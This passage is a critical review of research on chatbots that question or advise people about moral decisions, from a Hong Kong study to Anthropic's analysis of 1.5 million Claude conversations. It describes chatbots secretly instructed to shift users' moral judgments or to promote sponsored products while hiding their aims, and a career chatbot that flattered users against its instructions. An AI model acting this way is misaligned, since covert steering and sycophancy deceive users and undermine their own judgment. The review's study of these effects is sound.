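But users will not think hard about a question that seems pointless. Sonja has more reason to check her work when a colleague trained in statistics asks about it than when Rahij repeats his joke. The assistant therefore has to be credible enough that people take its questions seriously, but not so credible that they treat the questions as instructions.

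Designers may find this balance hard to achieve because it depends so much on the user. In the laptop experiments, people moved toward a chatbot's recommendation even when it gave no reasons. Someone with that habit could treat a Socratic question as a hint. Tom might hear "Should they have refused?", take it as a recommendation to lend the money, and agree. The transcript would look the same as if he had changed his mind for good reasons.

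### Whether a decision needs a dialogue

Lara argues that people who accept advice without a Socratic dialogue have not identified with that advice through reflection. But people can reflect without anyone questioning them, as they do when they read, and Volkman and Gabriels themselves compare the AI mentors they propose to interactive books.

Suppose instead that Tom receives a short recommendation to lend Ruth £1,200, on the grounds that losing her home is too harsh a consequence for renting an expensive flat. He thinks about it overnight and phones Ruth. He remembers the café without prompting, decides that the reason is a good one and sends the money. He has tested the advice against his own experience and accepted the value behind it, so the decision seems to be his own by Lara's definition of autonomy, even though the system proposed it first.

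Suppose a user talks with a Socratic assistant for an hour. He answers five "why" questions in a row, runs out of replies and gives in. Although he participated at every step, his decision may owe more to exhaustion than to judgment. Running out of replies also does not show that he was wrong, because people sometimes hold sound views that they cannot put into words.

So dialogue is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision to be a person's own, and accepting advice after considering it can be enough. It is hard to tell whether someone has considered the advice. One sign is that Tom can say what would have made him refuse, such as Ruth having gambled away the rent. Another is that he would apply the same reason in other cases, perhaps to a friend in Ruth's position whom he likes less.

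The practical case for dialogue is stronger than Lara's philosophical one. Dialogue makes Tom commit to an answer, state his reason and respond to at least one challenge, all of which he could easily skip if he were only given a recommendation. It takes time, so it makes most sense when a decision is hard to reverse or the person is unsure what matters.

The assistant could also combine questioning with advice by asking Tom for his answer, challenging it once or twice, and only then recommending an option and explaining why.

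## Two experiments with chatbots that discuss rather than advise

Tom's conversation about the loan was invented, but two research teams have studied real people talking to chatbots that discuss a question without recommending an answer. One team secretly instructed its chatbot to change people's moral judgments, and the other instructed its chatbot not to give advice.

### A coach with secret instructions

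For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, published in April 2026, researchers in Hong Kong recruited 53 people with an average age of 23. Each person went through eight rounds, each beginning with a short description of someone behaving badly, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. The participant rated how immoral this was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then gave both ratings again.

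Participants discussed the event in four rounds with the chatbot that posed as a neutral ethics coach. If a participant's first rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it, for example by asking about people the participant had overlooked. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by asking about motives and pressures. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random.

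The other four rounds served as a control. Participants still rated an immoral event twice, but in between they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated all eight events again. The average immorality ratings for the 26 of them whose ratings the chatbot had pushed in both directions were:

| | Before the conversation | Just after | Two weeks later |
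|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed up | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed down | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47 people who returned, the ratings that the chatbot pushed down went from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81.

The researchers say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later changes were small enough to be due to chance. Growth would also be unusual; in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), only 36% to 42% of a chatbot's immediate effect on political attitudes remained after a month.

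The raw averages are more useful here than the published effect sizes, which express a change relative to how much people vary. The largest effect size is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the results. Another is reported as 0.181, but applying a common formula to the accompanying test statistic, from 51 people, gives about 0.49.

It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. Participants rated single events, and a participant could decide that the manager in one event was less to blame and still care about fairness as much as before. People in a pilot study were only moderately confident in their ratings of these events, and punishment ratings did not change consistently.

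### Ratings that drift toward the middle

The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, but on average such ratings tend to move that way anyway when people are asked again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, a woman who usually thinks favouritism deserves about a 6 might give the manager an 8 on a day when her own boss has annoyed her. Two weeks later she is likely to give a lower rating, even if nobody has talked to her about it.

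The control row in the table looks reassuringly flat, but it mixes high and low ratings, so their drifts can cancel out.

The study's overall index of persuasion has the same problem. It divides the change in a rating by the first rating and counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive. In control rounds, which had no such direction, a rise counts as positive and a fall as negative. Suppose that in both conditions one rating drifts from 3 to 4 and another from 8 to 7. In the persuasion rounds both changes count as positive, and the index averages 0.23. In the control rounds they partly cancel, and it averages 0.10. This difference would make the chatbot seem persuasive even though it had no effect.

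The researchers address regression to the mean in a supplement, where they split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Over the five minutes, neither group of control ratings changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot pushed did. The difference was significant in both directions, though barely so for the downward push (p = 0.045). So the chatbot probably changed people's ratings immediately.

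The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. The supplement compares the ratings just after the conversation with those two weeks later. High control ratings fell significantly over this period, whereas the ratings that the chatbot had already pushed down did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the control ratings may simply have caught up, as in these invented numbers:

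| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed down | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| High control ratings | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

The control ratings fall and the others barely move, as in the supplement, but the chatbot's effect has shrunk from 0.5 points to 0.1. To check whether this happened, the researchers would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, and the supplement does not include that comparison. For the upward push, even the comparison they did make was not significant and involved only about 20 people.

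### Whether people noticed

After each round, participants rated how likable and convincing they found the chatbot. The coach and the control chatbot got similar ratings, and the researchers concluded that people were unaware of the coach's influence.

This doesn't follow, because a customer can know that a car salesman wants to sell her a car and still find him likeable and convincing. The two chatbots also discussed very different topics, and it is hard to say what being equally convincing about nepotism and cats would mean. The researchers do not report asking participants whether they suspected anything.

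Other experiments show that such ratings can fail to reflect how much an AI system influenced people, or whether they were aware of its influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI system got 59.2% of people to reconsider a decision when it fitted its arguments to their circumstances, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Fitting the arguments did not detectably change people's ratings of the system's likeability, trustworthiness and other qualities, but they reported that it had influenced them more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people rated AI advisors as more convincing than human ones, but donated no differently after talking to either.

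It is better to ask people directly whether the AI guided them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) included the question "Did you feel that the AI guided your opinion?" In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), people described an AI coach in their own words, and 70% commented on how directive or steering it was.

Direct questions can also show that people noticed very little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote those books. Only 22.3% of that chatbot's users reported any bias, and only 14.6% reported any when the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing. The people in Hong Kong may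 therefore also have failed to notice that they were being pushed, but their ratings of the chatbot can't establish that.

Hidden persuasion may have much less effect in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For one group, the chatbot was instructed to slip in arguments against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved another group by 0.49 points. People in the first group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but they trusted it just as much.

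This is only partly reassuring, because the hidden arguments were brief and 40% of the group never encountered one. Someone who asks a chatbot about a moral problem has already raised the subject, and may discuss it for much longer than five minutes.

### An assistant that declined to advise

The second experiment, from May 2026, used a chatbot that did not promote any conclusion. For *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) recruited 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to leave a job, have a child or care for a family member. Participants did not have to reach a decision. They first wrote down their thoughts alone, then exchanged at least ten turns with the chatbot, which only asked questions. If they asked for advice, it replied that it could not give any.

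There were two versions of the assistant, each used by 64 people and built on the same small language model. The basic version had general instructions to broaden and deepen people's thinking. The adaptive version also kept track of what each person had written about. It sorted their thoughts into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience, and gave each category a score:

score = number of thoughts + number of supporting details

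The daughter in the care-home example might write three thoughts about circumstances (her father's falls, the cost of the home and the lack of a night carer) and support them with four details, giving circumstances a score of 7. If she mentions her guilt once without explaining it, feelings score 1. Past experience scores 0 because she doesn't mention it. The adaptive version could then ask about past experience, such as what she has seen of other families in this position, or it could return to her guilt and ask her to say more.

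Tarvirdians and colleagues used software to count words associated with different kinds of thinking. In conversations with the basic version, people mostly used "cognitive" words, such as those about causes or uncertainty. With the adaptive version, they used a more even mix of cognitive, emotional and "intuitive" words. The researchers also asked whether the questions had helped people integrate "head, heart, and gut". Of those who used the adaptive version, 72% agreed, compared with 44% for the basic one. The shares who said the questions had helped them elaborate on their thoughts did not differ significantly (72% and 79%).

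The adaptive version's questions could explain much of this. It had prepared questions about people's "gut feelings", what their heart wanted and their past experiences. The software counts past-tense verbs as intuitive, and people answering questions about their past will naturally use the past tense. They will also remember that the assistant mentioned their heart and gut.

Tarvirdians and colleagues also say that the adaptive version preserved people's own styles of thinking. But people who used the most intuitive words when writing alone used far fewer with either version, and the same was true of emotional words. Regression to the mean would produce such a fall, because the researchers grouped these people by their unusually high first scores. It doesn't affect the main comparison, because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random.

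The basic version is more interesting for the Socratic proposal because, although it favored no particular decision, people with quite different starting styles all moved toward the same analytical way of discussing their problems. The researchers did not measure people's decisions or values, so the experiment can't show whether the questions affected what anyone decided.

Ten participants were frustrated that the assistant only asked questions, or had expected advice as well.

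### Questioning compared with advice

The obvious next experiment would be to give people a moral problem, randomly assign them a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives advice, and measure the effect on their decisions and values. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all of this, but several come close.

*Thinking Assistants* (2023) reports an experiment with 80 people. Participants reflected more often with an assistant that asked questions based on expert knowledge than with one that only gave expert advice or one that asked uninformed questions. This supports asking questions, at least as a way to make people think. It also suggests that good questions require knowledge, and that this knowledge gives the questioner more ways to steer people.

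*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI recommendations with a tool that let people explore the evidence without one. The 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text. Because this task has right answers, the researchers could measure how well people distinguished texts that contained the theme from texts that didn't and, separately, how readily they said yes. They could therefore tell whether an advisor had helped people distinguish the texts or had only made them more or less willing to say yes. Researchers can't make the same calculation for the daughter's promise, because there is no agreed answer to check hers against.

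*Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments on contested values with 5,000 people. AI-led Socratic dialogue made people with extreme positions on issues such as abortion more moderate than similar people who had only received help with their grammar. Regression to the mean does not explain the difference, because extreme views in the comparison group could drift too. Participants felt equally in control of their views whether or not they had the dialogue. That is encouraging, but people who don't notice being influenced would presumably feel in control as well. Neither experiment included a chatbot that gave advice.

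Talking to a chatbot may not work better than answering a list of questions. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial in which people thought about their careers for four days. Some talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions on a form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the chatbot users ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful.

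The form asked for each decision once, whereas the chatbot asked again when people hesitated. The people with the most doubt at the end were those it had pressed most often. This may be because pressure creates doubt, but doubtful people also hesitate more, so the chatbot presses them more. Doubt is also not always bad, since some of these people may have been about to commit to the wrong career.

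### Telling revision from steering

Suppose a participant in Hong Kong gives the manager's favouritism an 8. The chatbot asks whether the manager's family might have pressured him. She remembers her uncle pestering her father for a job and lowers her rating to 6. An honest coach could have asked the same question, so someone reading the transcript could not tell whether she had revised her judgment or the chatbot had steered her.

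The difference is that the chatbot chose its questions to move her rating, regardless of what was true of the manager. It brought up family pressure because she had said 8. If she had said 3, it would have asked about the colleagues who deserved the promotion.

But an honest coach might also challenge whatever view a person starts with, and Lara's Socratic assistant would do much the same. If the Hong Kong chatbot had told participants that it would argue against every first answer, the same five minutes could have been a useful exercise, because they would have known they were hearing one side and could have supplied the other. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Persuasion can offer reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in how people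 make judgments.

Disclosing a chatbot's aims can make it much less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their attitudes shifted by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, and by 13.1 when the chatbot was labeled as an AI. The shift was only 6.3 points when they also saw its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Smith and colleagues tested an interface that flagged a chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. People who used it moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective.

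Disclosure does not always help. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found that a chatbot steered people toward the worse of two investment funds just as effectively when they knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Perhaps people can ignore a general statement of interest more easily than the chatbot's actual instructions. A smaller shift is also not necessarily a better result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence, so some people may have dismissed good arguments because they disliked the campaign behind them.

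A second sign of revision is that the person can restate the reason for her new view and apply it to other cases. The eight events in the Hong Kong experiment also included a judge who takes a friend's case and a player who passes the ball only to close friends. If the participant now thinks that personal ties partly excuse favouritism, she should probably rate the judge and the player less harshly as well, even if she spent those rounds talking about cats. If she changed only her rating of the manager, she may have gone along with the chatbot. The researchers have the ratings and recorded the conversations, so they could still check this.

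The third sign is that she stands by her new view after learning how the chatbot was instructed. Salvi and colleagues tested something close to this. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead, and about a third kept it. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. Among people whose chatbot had promoted those books, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, so most of those who had first kept it stood by their choice.

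However, the only alternative was a dollar, so a reader who would have picked a different novel without the chatbot might still prefer this one to the money. The share also fell by five points among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels from the start, so discovering the promotion can't be the only cause of the fall.

Researchers also need to record what people believe before explaining anything to them, because the explanation can change how they remember the conversation. For this reason, interviewers for *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) revealed a chatbot's hidden strategies in stages.

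Neither of the two main experiments tested any of the three signs:

| | Hong Kong experiment | Reflecti-Mate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in judgment or decision | Measured three times | Not measured |
| Effect of disclosing the chatbot's aims | Not tested, aims kept secret | Not tested, though the assistant said it could not advise if asked |
| Reasons the person can restate | Conversations recorded, reasons not assessed | Types of words counted, reasons not assessed |
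| Endorsement after learning the instructions | Not measured | Not measured |

Showing people the instructions would not always be enough, because chatbots do not always follow them. The career chatbot that Nepal and colleagues studied had instructions to avoid flattery and challenge people gently. It praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. Someone who read those instructions afterwards and stood by her career plan would be doing so in the mistaken belief that the chatbot had challenged it.

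## How much users handed over in 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the question and told the chatbot how to behave. A company that runs a chatbot can also look at what users ask for when nobody has set them a task. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Its four authors work at Anthropic, ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, so Anthropic was partly studying its own product.

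They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could pressure her into putting the economy first when she cares more about the environment. Or, if she were short of time, she could ask it to write her public comment, which could misstate her position.

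Transcripts rarely reveal what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, that the user would leave value judgments to Claude, and that the user would have it handle value-laden actions, such as breaking up with someone. They point out that seeing a doctor carries similar potential, because the doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient knows about the illness, but whether the patient ends up worse off depends on what the doctor does.

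### Ratings by a model

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. It also discarded those in which the user meant harm, because the researchers did not want Claude to empower those users.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the rest and graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. If a risk was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. It then described what it had seen. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers. The quotations in these summaries illustrate what users said but are not their exact words.

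People rated a test set of conversations, and more than 95% of Opus's grades were within one grade of theirs. This test is lenient because, with four grades, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one grade of every human rating except "severe".

Even a small error rate can also distort a count of rare cases. If Opus wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would add about 750 false cases, while the most common severe risk appeared in only about 1,140 conversations. Some severe cases were probably missed too, because the first filter dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Opus may also miss some of the same problems as the Claude models it was grading, and rate a verdict as reasonable because it would have given the same one. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

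### When moral advice counted as a risk

The grades for value judgments depend on how much of the judging the user leaves to Claude. In this table, the examples for the two lower grades are invented, and those for the two higher grades come from the study.

| Grade | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives | The daughter asks what people usually consider before moving a parent into care |
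| Mild | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion but keeps authority | She asks whether Claude thinks her promise still counts, then decides |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for value judgments, and Claude becomes the judge of right and wrong | "Tell me if I'm a good person" |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | "I only trust your ethical guidance" |

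A conversation can change someone's moral views and still get the lowest grade. If the daughter hears three views of promises, finds one convincing and changes her mind, Claude has helped her clarify her values and the conversation should count as harmless. The definition of disempowerment also allows for this, because a change in someone's behaviour counts against Claude only if it takes the person further from the truth or from their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

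These rules separate learning from delegation fairly well when Claude openly gives a verdict. They would work less well for detecting influence through questions. The Hong Kong coach might well have received the grade "none", because it did not openly pass judgment.

The ratings can also flag advice that was right. In one group of severe cases, Claude called people's partners "manipulative" or "abusive" and told users to leave them. Some of those partners presumably were abusive. Opus, like Claude, had only the user's account, so it could identify a confident verdict but couldn't check whether it was true.

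### How often it happened

Severe cases of each risk occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

| Risk | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments left to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Value-laden actions left to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Including moderate cases changes the order of the three categories. The researchers' summaries drew on 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, 7,883 for value judgments and 13,172 for actions. If those came from the same 1.5 million conversations, the rates were at least 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.9%. So people were most likely to hand over decisions about what to do or say, though usually not to the degree that a severe rating requires.

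The risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. The figure was about 5% for society and culture, about 5% for health, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A person who asks Claude about a marriage is therefore much more likely to be handing over a judgment than users are overall.

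Even low rates involve many people when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Users seem to decide for themselves how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations. Conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51%, so about one in fifty election or voting conversations included such a request. More often, people asked things like where a candidate stood on an issue.

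In the conversations flagged for value judgments, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely challenged the answer. Most of the verdicts concerned other people's character, and in some conversations Claude divided the blame in a dispute by percentage. Users mostly kept asking about the same situation instead of asking Claude to judge more and more areas of their lives.

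### "It wasn't me"

In the conversations flagged for actions, Claude most often wrote complete scripts. One summary describes users who asked what to say to a romantic interest and received the exact wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. They sent the message with few or no changes, then came back for the next one. Some of these conversations had more than 100 exchanges.

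Another summary covers about 50 cases in which users regretted sending partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Users said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some had lost a relationship or made a quarrel worse.

All of them had the final say, since Claude could not send the messages. They had also chosen to ask, described the situation and in some cases warmly approved the draft. But they had not contributed the wording, which is a large part of the decision in a message to a former partner because it determines how much the sender admits and whether they leave room for further contact.

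The regret is hard to interpret because many of the messages went badly. A man whose message gets him blocked has a reason to regret and disown it, even if he wrote it himself. If he had received a warm reply, he might have thought the same words sounded just like him. Researchers could keep the outcome from affecting people's judgment by asking them, before any reply arrives, whether the message sounds like them.

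The count also depends on users coming back to complain. Opus analyzed each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who regretted a message privately or mentioned it in a new chat. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures a lower bound. This applies especially to value judgments, where they found no signs of actual harm in the December sample. Someone who has adopted Claude's opinion of her husband will probably think of it as her own and see nothing to report.

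### The rise from late 2024 to late 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with at least a moderate risk rose between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincides with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the share climbed over several months and did not jump at the release, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users also talked more about the riskiest topics as the year went on, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise either, because the share of risky conversations rose within those topics too.

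Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or the people who rate conversations may have changed, which could produce a rise even if nobody handed over more than before. Suppose 1,000 people rate conversations about relationships. Of these, 400 complain that Claude lost track of what they said, and 80 of the other conversations are risky. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, only 700 ratings remain, and the risky share rises from 8% to 11% even though there are still 80 risky conversations. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and say they can't attribute the rise to any one cause.

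### Whether deferring is disempowering

Sharma and colleagues think that deferring disempowers a person only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's values. They do not think deference is bad in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to accept someone else's authority.

The study's definition is more permissive than Lara's view, and it avoids much of the philosophical dispute about moral deference. Suppose the daughter asks Claude every evening what to do about her father, always follows the advice, and would have reached the same answers herself after a week's thought. She has lost nothing by the study's definition, but Lara would say that she has stopped deciding.

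But the grades do not follow the definition closely. Opus could not check whether Claude's answers fitted the daughter's values, so it would grade her on how much she delegated, and she could easily receive the top grade. The study therefore measured something close to what worries Lara, but not whether it caused the harm in the study's own definition. That choice is defensible when the grader can't see people's values, but it means the rate of severe potential doesn't show how often harm occurred.

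The researchers' view of values is also in tension with their tolerance of deference. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering them even if it means well. If so, the daughter's evenings with Claude are worrying even though every answer suited her, because she is doing very little to discover her own values.

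Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse or thoughts of suicide, and they think safety should come first in those cases. Someone in danger may need to be told whom to call before being asked about their values. Vulnerable users' conversations were also more likely to carry one of the three risks, so some of the delegation in the study may have been appropriate.

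### Why users approved

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk. This held for all three risks, and the pattern was similar across topics.

Sharma and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret the ratings. They may be a poor guide to what people want, because users give them before they know how the advice turned out. Or people may really want to defer, and give good ratings because Claude let them.

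Ratings of conversations in which harm seemed to have happened appear to support the first reading. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgment and showed signs of regret. It was above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it. But Opus often identified the harmful actions by the user's regret, so that group was almost bound to give low ratings, and its ratings don't show how many of the satisfied users would change theirs later.

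Users' persistent requests for verdicts support the second reading. Some participants in the Reflecti-Mate experiment also wanted advice. But wanting advice is not quite the same as wanting to defer, since a person can ask for an opinion in order to argue with it.

The simplest explanation, which neither reading mentions, may be that the verdicts were often flattering. A woman who asks whether she handled a quarrel correctly, and hears that she did and that her sister is toxic, has reason to be pleased that Claude took her side as well as that it spared her a decision. The study's results on distorted beliefs fit this explanation, since the most common problem was that Claude agreed too readily with what users already thought. Researchers could test it by comparing users' approval of verdicts for and against them. People who want to hand over the decision should be fairly content with both.

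Developers use human ratings in training, often through a preference model, a program that learns to predict which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts, selected as likely to draw out replies that take over the user's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model picked the ones it predicted people would prefer. Having more replies to choose from made little difference to how often the reply it picked took over the user's judgment.

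So this preference model pushed Claude neither toward taking over, as raw approval ratings might have, nor away from it. The model that graded the replies was also unreliable. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one reply had added a phrase like "but you know best", which may be polite but probably doesn't change who decides.

### What developers now tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The new version includes human agency among its five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability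 to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec that describes two ways a model can fail. It can follow instructions literally or aim for immediate approval, which is of little use when the user has overlooked something, or it can be paternalistic and privately decide what the user "really" wants. The Spec's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

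That instruction would have suited the people who said "it wasn't me". Before writing the message, Claude could have asked what they hoped would happen next, or whether they wanted to sleep on it, and it would still have written the message if they insisted.

An angry email is an easy case, however, because most people would welcome the warning. A harder case is a man who asks for the fiftieth time what to text his girlfriend and wants only the text. He has made his wishes clear, and warning him every time would be tiresome. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

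Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can override, and that the model may take a side when someone asks it to. A user who wants a verdict can therefore probably get one. This respects a considered choice to defer, but nearly everyone in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged asked for a verdict.

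Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* has a similar role for Claude. It sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends, shapes Claude's training and overrides the company's other guidance where they conflict. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude presumably relies more on its own reading of the man with the texts when deciding how much to hand back to him.

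OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. Training can also lead models away from these documents. Developers now train models partly on material generated from such texts, but according to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still plays a central part. If users keep rewarding verdicts, that feedback will favour models that give them.

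Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on how people feel about advice in the longer term, and having the assistants check in with users occasionally. They also published the prompts that Opus used for its ratings. OpenAI could run these prompts on ChatGPT conversations, and Anthropic could run them on conversations with newer versions of Claude. That would test the written rules much better than just reading the rules.
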